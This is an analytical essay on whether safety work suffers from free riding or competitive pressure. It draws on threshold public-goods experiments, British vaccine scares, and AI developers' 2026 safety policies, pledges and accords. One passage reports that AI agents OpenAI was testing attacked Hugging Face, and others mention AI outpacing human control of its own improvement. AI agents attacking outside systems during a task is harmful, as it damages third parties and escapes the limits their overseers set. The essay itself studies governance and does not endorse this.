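| $0 to $240 | $101 | $107 | $11 | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84–156 | $109 | $156 | $99 | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108–132 | $124 | $132 | $125 | 61% |

Groups facing the widest range of possible targets usually failed, but free riding was not the main reason. They paid about nine times as much as selfish players would have. Even if they had paid the total that was best for the group, they would have had only a 44% chance of success, because meeting the highest possible target would have taken all their money.

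Free riding did more damage after the narrower warning. Players could have reached $132 and removed all danger by paying about $1.30 more each. Instead, they left a 39% chance of losing about $17 each. Only two of the ten groups reached $132, since a player who paid extra bore the whole cost of making all six players safer. Groups paid more with this warning than with no warning, but with only ten groups in each condition, the improvement in their chance of success was not statistically significant.

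Uncertainty did even more harm when players had only one round. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) found that groups could cope with not knowing how large a loss would be, but that cooperation collapsed when they didn't know where the threshold was. A follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how much uncertainty about the threshold it takes for cooperation to collapse.

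Ten players could each buy up to ten chips at €0.10 apiece and up to ten more at €1. Every chip returned €0.05 to each player, but if the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each player lost €15. When players knew the threshold was 150 chips, 80% of groups reached it. When they knew only that it was between 100 and 200, between 135 and 165, or between 140 and 160, no group reached it. When the range was 145 to 155, 40% did.

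A short calculation accounts for most of this pattern. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range W chips wide, one more chip within the range raises the chance of success by 1/W. It is therefore worth

0.05 + 15/W

euros to the player who buys it. That comes to €0.20 for a range of 100 chips, €0.80 for a range of 20 and €1.55 for a range of 10. An expensive chip costs €1, so a selfish player will buy one only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips. For the group as a whole, the same chip is worth ten times as much and is a bargain at every range tested. Here, unlike in the widest range of the Australian game, free riding does explain the failure.

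In McBride's model, described earlier, uncertainty can raise contributions if the benefit is large enough. Groups paid $124 after the narrower warning, compared with $119 when they knew the target, which may be a small sign of this effect. But a group that doesn't know the target has to pay more than the average requirement to be safe, and most groups didn't.

### Two vaccine scares in Britain

England and Wales provide a test outside the laboratory. Reports in 1974 that the whooping cough vaccine was dangerous reduced coverage from about 80% of young children to about 30%. After 1998, when reports linked the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine to autism, coverage fell from about 92% to 80%. Both times, coverage took four or five years to reach its lowest point.

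If free riding alone could cause such declines, they should have begun sooner. Bauch, Bhattacharyya and Ball (2010), in *Rapid Emergence of Free-Riding Behavior in New Pediatric Immunization Programs*, calculated that perfectly self-interested parents would start to skip a new vaccine within two to five years. Britain had been vaccinating against whooping cough since the 1950s, but uptake collapsed only after the reports of 1974. The calculated timing is only a rough guide, because it rests on a range of vaccine risks chosen to show different patterns, not on measured risks.

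Bauch and Bhattacharyya (2012), in *Evolutionary Game Theory and Social Learning Can Determine How Vaccine Scares Unfold*, asked whether free riding shaped the scares once they had begun. In their model, parents copy other parents who seem to be doing better. The share x who vaccinate changes at the rate

kx(1 − x)(L − w),

where L is the number of reported cases, w is the number at which the disease and the vaccine seem equally risky, and k is the speed of copying. When nearly everyone vaccinates, 1 − x is small because there are few refusers to copy. Coverage therefore falls slowly at first, which may be why it took years to reach the bottom. As cases rise above w, vaccination recovers.

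Bauch and Bhattacharyya estimate that the perceived risk of the whooping cough vaccine jumped 27-fold when the scare began, and that the perceived risk of the MMR vaccine jumped about fourfold. In their model, a 27-fold jump means that parents vaccinate only when there are 27 times as many cases as it took before. Free riding cannot explain the jump, because the jump is a change in beliefs about the vaccine.

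The recovery looks more like a response to the disease, since vaccination rose after each of two peaks in whooping cough in the 1980s. With data up to 1977, the model predicted the future badly, but once the data included the large outbreak of 1978, it predicted coverage and outbreaks fairly well for the next ten years. For MMR, where outbreaks were smaller and more irregular, it predicted little until 2005.

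Bauch and Bhattacharyya compared their model with simpler ones in which parents ignored each other, the disease or both. Their model usually fitted better, even after allowing for its complexity. But a model in which only the perceived risk of the vaccine changed, along a flexible curve that rose, levelled off and fell, did best in three of the four comparisons that included it. Nobody measured what parents believed over those years, so we can't tell from the data how much of the recovery came from fear of the disease rather than fading fear of the vaccine.

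### Free riding or distrust?

In *Vaccine Refusal is Not Free Riding*, Bradley and Navin support the objection described earlier by pointing out that many people who refuse vaccines have never heard of herd immunity or don't believe in it. Yaqub and colleagues (2014) reviewed research on why people refuse, and only one of 38 articles mentioned conscious free riding. *Individual decisions to vaccinate one's child or oneself* also rejected free riding as a motive, based on a 2017 experiment in which 1,919 Belgians chose between descriptions of vaccines.

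However, Ibuka and colleagues cite a survey in which parents said they would be less likely to vaccinate a child if most of the child's contacts had been vaccinated. Their student participants, who had no reason to distrust an imaginary vaccine, also did some free riding. These results show that people free ride when the choice is set out for them, but they don't show that many parents think this way at a clinic.

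Bradley and Navin also argue that refusal can't be free riding because it doesn't benefit the person who refuses. About 95% of people must be immune to prevent measles outbreaks, and the vaccine gives immunity to about 95% of those who are fully vaccinated. Coverage would therefore have to be 100%, so nobody could safely skip the vaccine. Serious side effects are also so rare that getting vaccinated is nearly always the better choice.

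Bauch and Earn's formula supports them on this point. If the measles vaccine is a thousandth as harmful as measles and, for simplicity, always works, self-interest would leave coverage less than a hundredth of a percentage point below a herd immunity threshold of 95%. For coverage to settle at 80%, parents would have to believe that the vaccine was three quarters as harmful as the disease. Free riding can produce a gap that large only when combined with a false belief about the vaccine.

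Bradley and Navin also make a weaker argument, that nobody can both contribute to herd immunity and benefit from it, because a person who is immune doesn't need protection from others. The philosopher Lucie White (2021) defended a link between refusal and free riding in *Can One Both Contribute to and Benefit from Herd Immunity?*, and Bradley and Navin answered in *Vaccine Refusal Is Still Not Free Riding*. Their argument is weaker because parents don't know in advance whether their child will be among the few for whom the vaccine fails. When they decide, vaccinating the child might protect others, and they also have a reason to want others vaccinated.

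The two explanations can also apply to the same parent. Someone who has read that a vaccine causes autism may still accept it during an outbreak and refuse it when the disease is rare. With parents like this, coverage will fall and recover much as it does in a model of free riders, even though they aren't trying to exploit anybody.

We therefore can't infer much about motives from coverage figures alone. The World Health Organization and UNICEF estimated that 84% of children worldwide received a first dose of measles vaccine in 2024 and 76% received a second. Sixty countries had large or disruptive outbreaks that year, up from 33 in 2022. In the United States, 92.5% of children starting kindergarten in the 2024–25 school year had received both doses. The country recorded more than 2,000 measles cases in 2025, the most since 1992. All of these coverage rates are below 95%, but many of the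 world's unvaccinated children live in places with war or few clinics, and their parents haven't refused the vaccine.

How to raise vaccination rates depends on why people don't get vaccinated. Ntais and Talias recommend subsidies when vaccination is costly or hard to obtain, but warn that paying people who distrust a vaccine may make it seem more dangerous.

### From students and parents to companies

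Five AI companies have some advantages over the students who bought shields. They know who the others are, they meet repeatedly, and they can announce plans and react to broken promises. In these respects they are closer to the Australian groups, nine in ten of which met a known target.

Those groups could also see exactly what everyone had paid. An AI company can see that a rival has published a safety report, but not how thorough the testing was. Nobody can tell the companies where the target is, or even give them a range as narrow as the one that helped in the experiments. When the range was wide, the Australian groups pledged less than they had proposed and then paid less than they had pledged. If nobody knows how much safety work is enough, an AI company's promise may also be weak evidence of what it will do.

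Companies are probably better than students at working out what serves their interests, so they would be less likely to risk losing 80 to save 5. But they might also be less generous. Players facing the widest range paid $101 when $11 would have best served their own interests, and a company's shareholders might not allow such generosity.

These games also leave out two temptations described earlier. Most of the harm an AI company causes may fall on the public, and the company may take customers from its rivals by skipping months of testing.

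A company that thinks the dangers of AI are exaggerated is like a parent who distrusts vaccines. The company skips the safety practice because it considers the work pointless, and would skip it even if no rival did the work. Its behavior could look just like free riding while three of the five companies are careful.

The difference would appear if the three stopped testing. A free rider would lose its protection and have a reason to start, much as parents returned to the whooping cough vaccine when the disease came back. A company that saw no danger would change nothing, and one that had been testing despite pressure from faster rivals would be tempted to test less.

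## How have AI developers responded to what their rivals do about safety?

Some evidence of how AI companies would react to their rivals is already public. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each publish a safety framework that lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for and the precautions it takes when it finds them. Parts of these frameworks deal with what other companies do. In the second half of 2026, the companies and their employees made several proposals for slowing down together.

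A company can relax its own safety efforts because its rivals have adopted a safety practice, which is free riding, or because they haven't, which is a response to competitive pressure. It might also become stricter in either situation, so there are four possible reactions.

| | Rivals are careful | Rivals are careless |
|---|---|---|
| The company relaxes | Free riding | Competitive pressure |
| The company becomes stricter | Matching | Stepping in |

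In the threshold game, a free rider contributes if an adopter drops out and the free rider's own contribution becomes pivotal. Players match one another once a group has passed its tipping point.

This test can't separate competition from the weakest-link problem, in which a company has less reason to be careful when its rivals are careless, even without a race. The reasons a company gives may help distinguish them, but companies choose what to publish, and few would announce that they plan to rely on their rivals' work.

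### Permission to relax

In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework and said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, publicly admit the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

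The clause is a clear case of competitive pressure, because it allows OpenAI to relax only when a rival is careless. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any such adjustment. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. In the earlier example of five companies and one disaster, the first company to drop its precautions raises the chance of disaster by 18 percentage points, to 23%. The next four raise it by just under 15, then about 12, 10 and 8 points. Suppose each company could relax as long as it added less than 15 points. If the first company broke this rule, the other four could all relax without breaking it, and the chance of disaster would rise to 67%. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival would limit the damage, but the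 least careful company would still set the standard that the others had to exceed.

### Security that works only if everyone has it

Google DeepMind published the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which covers severe risks from the most capable models, in May 2024. Version 3.0 followed in September 2025 and version 3.1 on 17 April 2026, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*, a summary of version 3.0, quotes Google as calling the safety and security of the most capable models "a global public good" and its protocols most effective when the whole industry adopts them. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, also reports that Google's security measures bring their full benefit only if other AI companies adopt them.

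Theft of model weights illustrates the problem. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without its safeguards. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models and four guard their weights perfectly. A thief can steal from the fifth and do just as much harm, so the four companies' security protects their own property but hardly makes the public safer.

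Google's statement fits the weakest-link view. It doesn't by itself justify Google relaxing its own safety measures, so it is neither free riding nor competitive pressure. But it could become an argument for delay, because a company that thinks an expensive measure is useless until everyone adopts it has a reason to wait.

Parts of Google's framework don't depend on what rivals do. ConductAtlas reports that Google won't release a model widely until an internal body has approved a written case for its safety. But the review of version 3.1 criticises Google for relying on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. That makes it harder for rivals to tell how careful Google is, which matters if their own promises depend on it.

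### Anthropic's two lists

Anthropic used to promise that it wouldn't train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. On 24 February 2026, it replaced that approach with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do (Anthropic, 2026). According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, some of the industry recommendations had been unilateral commitments in the old policy.

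Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4, effective 8 July) describes a collective action problem, in which the overall risk depends on several developers. It argues that if one developer paused while the rest went ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The first part of this argument resembles the weakest-link view, and the second is about competition.

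Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for. It loosened its promises because it expected rivals to be careless, which counts as competitive pressure by the test above. But a developer can loosen a promise without dropping the precaution, and Anthropic still expects to meet its recommendations for some dangers.

Anthropic's own commitments differ most from its recommendations for the industry where precautions are likely to be most burdensome. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections and expects to meet its industry recommendation. For models that could replace scarce experts in developing new weapons, it recommends protection against even well-resourced attackers, but its own commitment is to extend existing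 protections to more uses and share advice on the most worrying threats with policymakers. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends security that would stop thieves backed by the most powerful states, but its own commitment is to do ambitious security research, monitor its internal AI development thoroughly and publish risk reports with outside review.

Anthropic can also justify going ahead by arguing that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already create. If it does so when industry-wide risk is high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If the argument plays a major role, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report. This gives more people a chance to object than OpenAI's clause does. But the argument has the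 same weakness, because every company can make it about the others.

### Promises to match careful rivals

An appendix to Anthropic's policy sets out what the company will do in three situations. Two of the commitments cover "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
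| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay as long as necessary to make a strong case for safety, while it keeps a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case for safety | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
| Strong evidence that one competitor has a much better precaution, at a cost Anthropic could match | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

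In the second and third promises, Anthropic treats its rivals' precautions as a reason to take more of its own, whereas a free rider would treat them as a reason to take fewer. The second promise also resembles the pledges described earlier that bind a company only once a set number of others have joined, but it applies only if every relevant competitor is careful.

That condition is hard to meet. Suppose Anthropic has four competitors with such models, and each has an 80% chance of being careful and able to prove it. If these chances are independent, there is only a 41% chance that all four meet the condition. With eight competitors, the chance falls to 17%. A competitor that takes every precaution but keeps its work secret prevents the promise from taking effect, just as a careless one does. If two companies each promise only to match the other, they keep their promises whether both are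 careful or neither is.

None of the commitments requires a delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when the race models predict the most pressure to relax safety standards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but that leaves the decision to Anthropic.

These commitments may soon matter. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, says that by mid-November Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy while preparing to go public. At about the same time, the Future of Life Institute criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build its own successors.

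### From a staff petition to a White House accord

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research could make systems advance faster than people could understand or control them. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for setting a deliberate pace. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

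The signatories describe competitive pressure, and their main statement doesn't mention companies relying on one another's precautions. One of them, the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao, commented that no actor was willing to stop alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped the statement would create common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about the problem and knows that everyone else does too. That could help in a race where companies would be careful if they were sure enough that their rivals would be too. But a statement by employees gives a company little assurance about what its rivals' managers will do.

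Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for a slower pace of improvement, partly because agents that OpenAI was testing had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei wrote that every leading company should act as if the incident had been its own, since similar but less severe ones had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. This is an argument for becoming stricter after a rival's failure, though the reason is that the failure revealed a shared danger.

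Amodei's plan had three steps. Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to its employees', so they could check its practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step whatever its rivals did, but made the other two depend on cooperation. Anthropic's policy similarly accepted outside inspection without requiring rivals to do the same, but did not promise a unilateral slowdown.

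Several of Anthropic's rivals called for rules or tests that would also cover them, when they could have free ridden by welcoming Anthropic's evaluators and doing nothing themselves. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a House of Representatives proposal to make embedded evaluators compulsory for leading developers. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, suggested that rivals, including three or four leading Chinese companies, test one another's models before release. However, supporting a proposal is much easier than carrying it out, and a company can endorse a law that it doesn't expect to pass.

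Musk's idea would give the work to people with the skills and a motive to find faults, but they would also have a motive to exaggerate them, since delaying a rival's model is worth money. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing another arrangement, an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed the idea in a July essay and modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change a company's behavior without common standards, somewhere to report failures and rules that force companies to fix them.

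On 29 September, Elon Musk, OpenAI's president and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Donald Trump. The companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls, have an independent auditor assess them, and set up board committees to review the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". He also said the companies would police each other (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

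Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the companies' work, and said he would name someone to oversee the agreement. Rugaber and colleagues report that some critics found the agreement's language vague, which could make it hard for an auditor to say that a company had broken it.

A signatory's duties under the accord apparently don't depend on what the others do, so the accord is neither free riding nor a response to it. But it could create an opportunity to free ride. If customers and politicians come to trust all six companies because most of them have thorough audits, one company could choose a lenient auditor and still be trusted as much as the rest. Rugaber and colleagues also note that the companies were already taking some of the accord's measures or had promised to, so signing may not have changed much.

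Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the US is keeping to self-regulation. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on technology and society, told Rugaber and colleagues that only strong liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the danger. He argued that the race drives unsafe decisions whose consequences fall on the American people. Trump promised on the same day never to stifle AI's growth and said there was no second place in the race with China. The US and China had agreed a week earlier to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump saw little reason to cooperate further while the US was ahead.

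### Two proposals on one day

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace AI's progress more generally. By then, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

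The pause is evidence against the simplest form of the competition view, which predicts that no company will hold back alone. In September, the day before the White House meeting, OpenAI had similarly halted the rollout of a model over safety concerns. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing progress sometimes meant not training a model.

But a pause in general release doesn't necessarily slow development, because a company can keep training models and using them for its own research. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing development infeasible and undesirable. A company that is ahead also loses less by waiting, which may be why Anthropic's firmest promise to delay applies only while it leads.

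Amodei argues that careful companies can lead their rivals to become more careful, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Rivals can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and they also compete with it for staff. He asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few people have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, safety practices are strategic complements. However, his evidence is his own experience of recruiting, and a rival may be interested in a practice without adopting it.

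The writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that recruiting can have this effect but doubts that the strategy is worth its downsides. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic draws others into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade if the best practices are still far from good enough. Amodei concedes that the strategy works better for a leading company and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz also suspects that some candidates may name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how important the practice is.

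OpenAI made its own proposal, for AI capability limits shared by all the companies, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. Shared limits would relieve competitive pressure because no company would fall behind by respecting them. They help only if companies can measure what makes a model powerful. If a company could improve its model at real tasks without raising its score on the agreed measure, the limits would change how companies compete but might not slow them down.

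The table sets out what each step requires and how it fits the test.

| Step | Who has to act | What depends on others | Who stays outside | How outsiders can check | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, July | Nobody | Any slowdown | Companies and governments | Nothing to check | Describes competitive pressure |
| Embedded evaluators, September | Anthropic | Nothing | Rivals, unless they volunteer or a law covers them | Evaluators' findings | Neither |
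| Industry standards body, under discussion in September | Nobody yet | Whether companies join | Any developer that doesn't join | Tests before release | A possible remedy for competitive pressure |
| White House accord, September | Six companies, voluntarily | No stated condition | Chinese developers and other American ones | Auditors, if they publish their findings | Neither |
| Pause in general release, November | Anthropic | No stated condition | All rivals | Whether new models appear | Neither |
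| Shared capability limits, November | Nobody yet | The limits themselves | Any company that refuses | Whatever measure the companies agree on | A remedy for competitive pressure |

The steps companies have taken alone mostly concern inspection and release. Slowing development still depends on an agreement that nobody has reached.

### Safety agreement or cartel?

Some critics think such agreements would mainly protect companies that are already ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can produce a race to the bottom. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and was preparing to sell shares while describing a possible market of $30 trillion. Karpf argues that Amodei shouldn't set the pace even if his concern is sincere.

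Rivals that agree to slow AI development may violate competition law, so large AI companies have asked for an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) call that request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

An agreement to slow down is weak evidence that the companies are concerned about safety. Suppose two companies each earn 10 a year and spend 3 trying to overtake the other, without success. If both stop, each still earns 10 and saves 3. They would want an agreement to stop even if their products were perfectly safe, and their customers would lose the improvements that the spending paid for.

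The form of the agreement affects who gains. Suppose one company has reached 100 on some measure of ability and another has reached 80. If both may advance by 10 a year, the leader stays 20 ahead. If neither may pass 120, the second company can catch up. A limit on the rate of progress therefore suits the leader better than a limit on ability. Amodei wrote that coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is more reassuring to a leader than to its competitors. Whether OpenAI's proposal would favor the leader depends on which limit the companies chose.

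Compulsory audits could also favor large companies. A $10 million audit would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but 10% of the revenue of one that earns $100 million. So far the accord puts the cost only on large companies, but that could change because it leaves open whether its steps will become law. In its policy, Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary paperwork, and Amodei also argues that new laws shouldn't weaken companies' liability for harm. A company that wanted only protection from competitors would have less reason to accept that liability, though a rich company can survive lawsuits that would ruin a small one.

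Others welcome self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the White House accord a positive step in many ways but notes that it leaves questions unanswered.

The critics could be right even if competitive pressure is real. Companies may need an agreement before they can be careful, and they may also profit from it. Outsiders can make that profit less of a problem by having someone other than the companies set the limits and by letting new competitors in on the same terms.

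### Has any company relaxed because its rivals were safe?

None of the published clauses described here from the three companies allows a company to drop a precaution simply because enough rivals have adopted it. No company gave that reason for its conduct in the events of 2026 either.

The closest thing to a developer's response to its rivals' safety measures is a passage about stolen model weights in Anthropic's recommendations for the industry. Anthropic thinks that companies with the most capable models should protect their weights from the strongest attackers outside a credible, industry-wide safety regime. Companies inside the regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". A company could therefore spend less on defending itself from a rival because that rival was safe.

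This would be a real case of needing fewer precautions because of those other people took, much as countries could stop vaccinating against smallpox after its eradication. But it wouldn't be free riding, because every company that benefited would also be following the regime's rules. The regime doesn't exist yet, so nobody has benefited in this way.

The lack of examples is weak evidence that free riding doesn't happen, since a company that never starts a practice because a rival already does the work has no decision to announce. Free riding is also only possible when a practice protects people from other companies' systems, and few practices in these frameworks do that.

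Repairing shared software is a better place to look for free riding. A company could leave the search for flaws to Anthropic and its partners, install the repairs and never mention this in its safety framework. Showing that it was free riding would require evidence that it had planned its own search and cancelled it after learning of Anthropic's. That evidence might be in the company's budget and internal messages, but it would not be in its public promises.

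The order in which companies acted is no more conclusive. OpenAI halted a rollout in September, Anthropic paused general release in November, and OpenAI proposed shared limits on the day that pause became public. This looks more like matching than free riding, but the companies may have been responding separately to the Hugging Face attack and the growing speed of AI research. In that case, each might have done the same whatever its rivals did.
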